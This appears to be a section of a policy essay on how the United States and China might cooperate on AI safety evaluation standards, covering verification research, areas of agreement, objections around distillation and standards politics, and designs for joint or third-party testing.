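They find that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and writing protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Verification means checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power went into training a model, ideally without learning anything else. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols carry less risk because they mostly record what all the parties already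 know.

The part of a joint evaluation standard that fixes the number of attempts, the tools and the reporting format is a protocol, which puts it in the easier group. Sessions in which American and Chinese testers show each other how to get the best hacking performance out of a model are evaluation work, which is in the harder group. The ranking therefore supports a modest public document but counts against the private sessions that would make it precise. The ranking rests on the researchers' judgement rather than on measurements, and they say that rivals need not avoid the harder areas.

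Siddiqui and colleagues studied where the two countries already agree. They collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese, and graded the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement but also key differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

Agreement between the two sides was strong on reliability and openness towards users, moderate on model evaluations, adversarial testing and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy and risk assessments. Both governments wanted standard evaluations, but for different dangers. A Chinese state-linked think tank put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same scheme as gambling and pornography. American documents addressed whether AI made a chemical or biological weapon easier to build.

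The grades are dated. The American documents rely heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded, so the two governments may now agree less. Chinese laboratories now test for hacking, biological risks and deception much as American ones do, so testers in the two countries probably agree more. The two papers are also not independent, because Saad Siddiqui was a lead contributor to both.

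Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss security-related tests directly and that standards bodies keep to commercial product safety. But the American export exemption and China's proposed automatic licence both favour work on standards. A private exchange between officials about hacking tests that wasn't meant to produce a published standard would qualify for neither, though the two governments could still license it.

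### Objections and replies

In September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation to copy abilities from American models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation "groundless". American officials who believe it won't want to show Chinese testers how to get more out of a model.

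Bucknall and colleagues reply that rivals can choose subjects that don't carry this risk, such as false or biased answers, or the theory of how to measure models reliably. They are right, but this leaves out hacking and biology, the main reasons to want a frontier standard. A method can still cover those subjects in general terms by specifying the budget and how to treat refusals, without including the best prompts.

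Some evidence also supports the complaint that states use standards to gain influence. World Trade Organization rules require countries to prefer international standards to domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese organisations have pushed favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that these rules then provide a pretext for imposing them on foreign companies in China. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential bodies still work well. China has reason for suspicion too, since CAISI's official duties include helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

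Either side could at least detect a biased evaluation method. If a Chinese proposal made Chinese models look safer than they are, American testers could run it on open-weight models alongside their own tests and publish the difference. Bias in the choice of topics is harder to expose. A standard that covers misleading political narratives would suit Washington, and one confined to content security would suit Beijing, even if every measurement were accurate.

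Promises on AI are also hard to enforce. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed incident channel would do little to reduce competition and gave private companies no role. The article also notes that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University answers that, for an incident channel, the two countries need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities and don't have to trust each other first.

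Sun's answer works better for incidents than for tests, because a government gains from a warning about an attack even if it distrusts the sender but gains little from a safety score it doesn't believe. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thinks arms control is the wrong model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic.

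3GPP's specifications are voluntary too, but companies follow them without a treaty because a phone that doesn't meet them can't connect to the network. AI developers, by contrast, can skip a safety test and still sell their models.

The last objection is that each country sees the other as the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" and that the United States should slow China's progress, although he also said that pacing AI development worldwide would require Chinese cooperation. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry answered by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Even some arguments for talks sound hostile. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché who valued talks for what they revealed about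 China's vulnerabilities, also spoke of learning "how to exploit" them, according to Chow.

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University says a formal agreement may be nearly impossible but isn't necessary, because the two presidents can make cooperation politically possible just by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua goes a little further in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), saying the two countries should discuss the risks and, if possible, develop common rules.

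In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with its Cold War enemy, the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Describing a sandbox for testing AI models might also reveal nothing sensitive, but sharing a set of hacking prompts would.

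American telecom companies also worked under a government that regarded Huawei as a threat, but many earned income that depended on a standard Huawei was helping to write. The leading American AI companies have no comparable income at stake, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that the United States must protect its lead. No American AI company has as much reason to defend a joint test as Qualcomm had to defend 3GPP.

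### Designs for a joint test

The most familiar proposal is a neutral host. Singapore would be a natural candidate, since its testers have already run joint exercises with American and British testers. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version, a shared international computing cluster that would let every partner trust the machines that produced a result. They warn that partners might tamper with the shared infrastructure or misuse its computing power.

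A host could make travel and publicity easier, but American export rules would still apply to US technology. Location also seems to have mattered little to 3GPP, which arranged meetings in both Dalian and Boston in 2026.

The two sides could instead publish their methods while each tests its own models. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes a similar way to start sharing information about incidents, which he calls "selective sharing." The countries would begin with limited information, some of it already public, and share more over time. Applied to evaluation, this approach leaks the least information and needs no licence for published material.

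The weakness of model evaluation is that neither side has to believe the other's scores, and researchers in Boston could repeat tests run in Hangzhou only if the models were open-weight. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint work on verifiable audits, which would let an outsider confirm that a reported result is accurate, but these methods are not ready for routine use.

A third party could also hold the secret questions. Boston and Hangzhou would each give it 100, and it would run a model on all 200 and return only the scores. Neither institute would see the other's questions, and a developer couldn't train on them in advance.

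If the model is closed and the third party sends its questions through the developer's ordinary service, the questions reach the developer's servers, which may record them. The developer could instead hand over the weights, but it won't want to. A sealed computing environment could in principle hold both the weights and the questions and release only a score. Early experiments suggest that such environments can keep test data private, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But both governments would have to trust the hardware and software, and either might suspect a backdoor. Developing the system in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, as the same researchers propose for verification tools, would reduce that suspicion.

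Developers would also need a reason to submit their models, and governments could supply one. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the dialogue should next address what developers must do before release. He sees American policy as the obstacle. If both governments required tests before release, a company releasing models in both countries would save money by passing one shared test instead of two, as a phone maker does. The savings would appeal most to Chinese developers, whose open-weight models already have American users. Anthropic and OpenAI would save little, because they restrict access in China.
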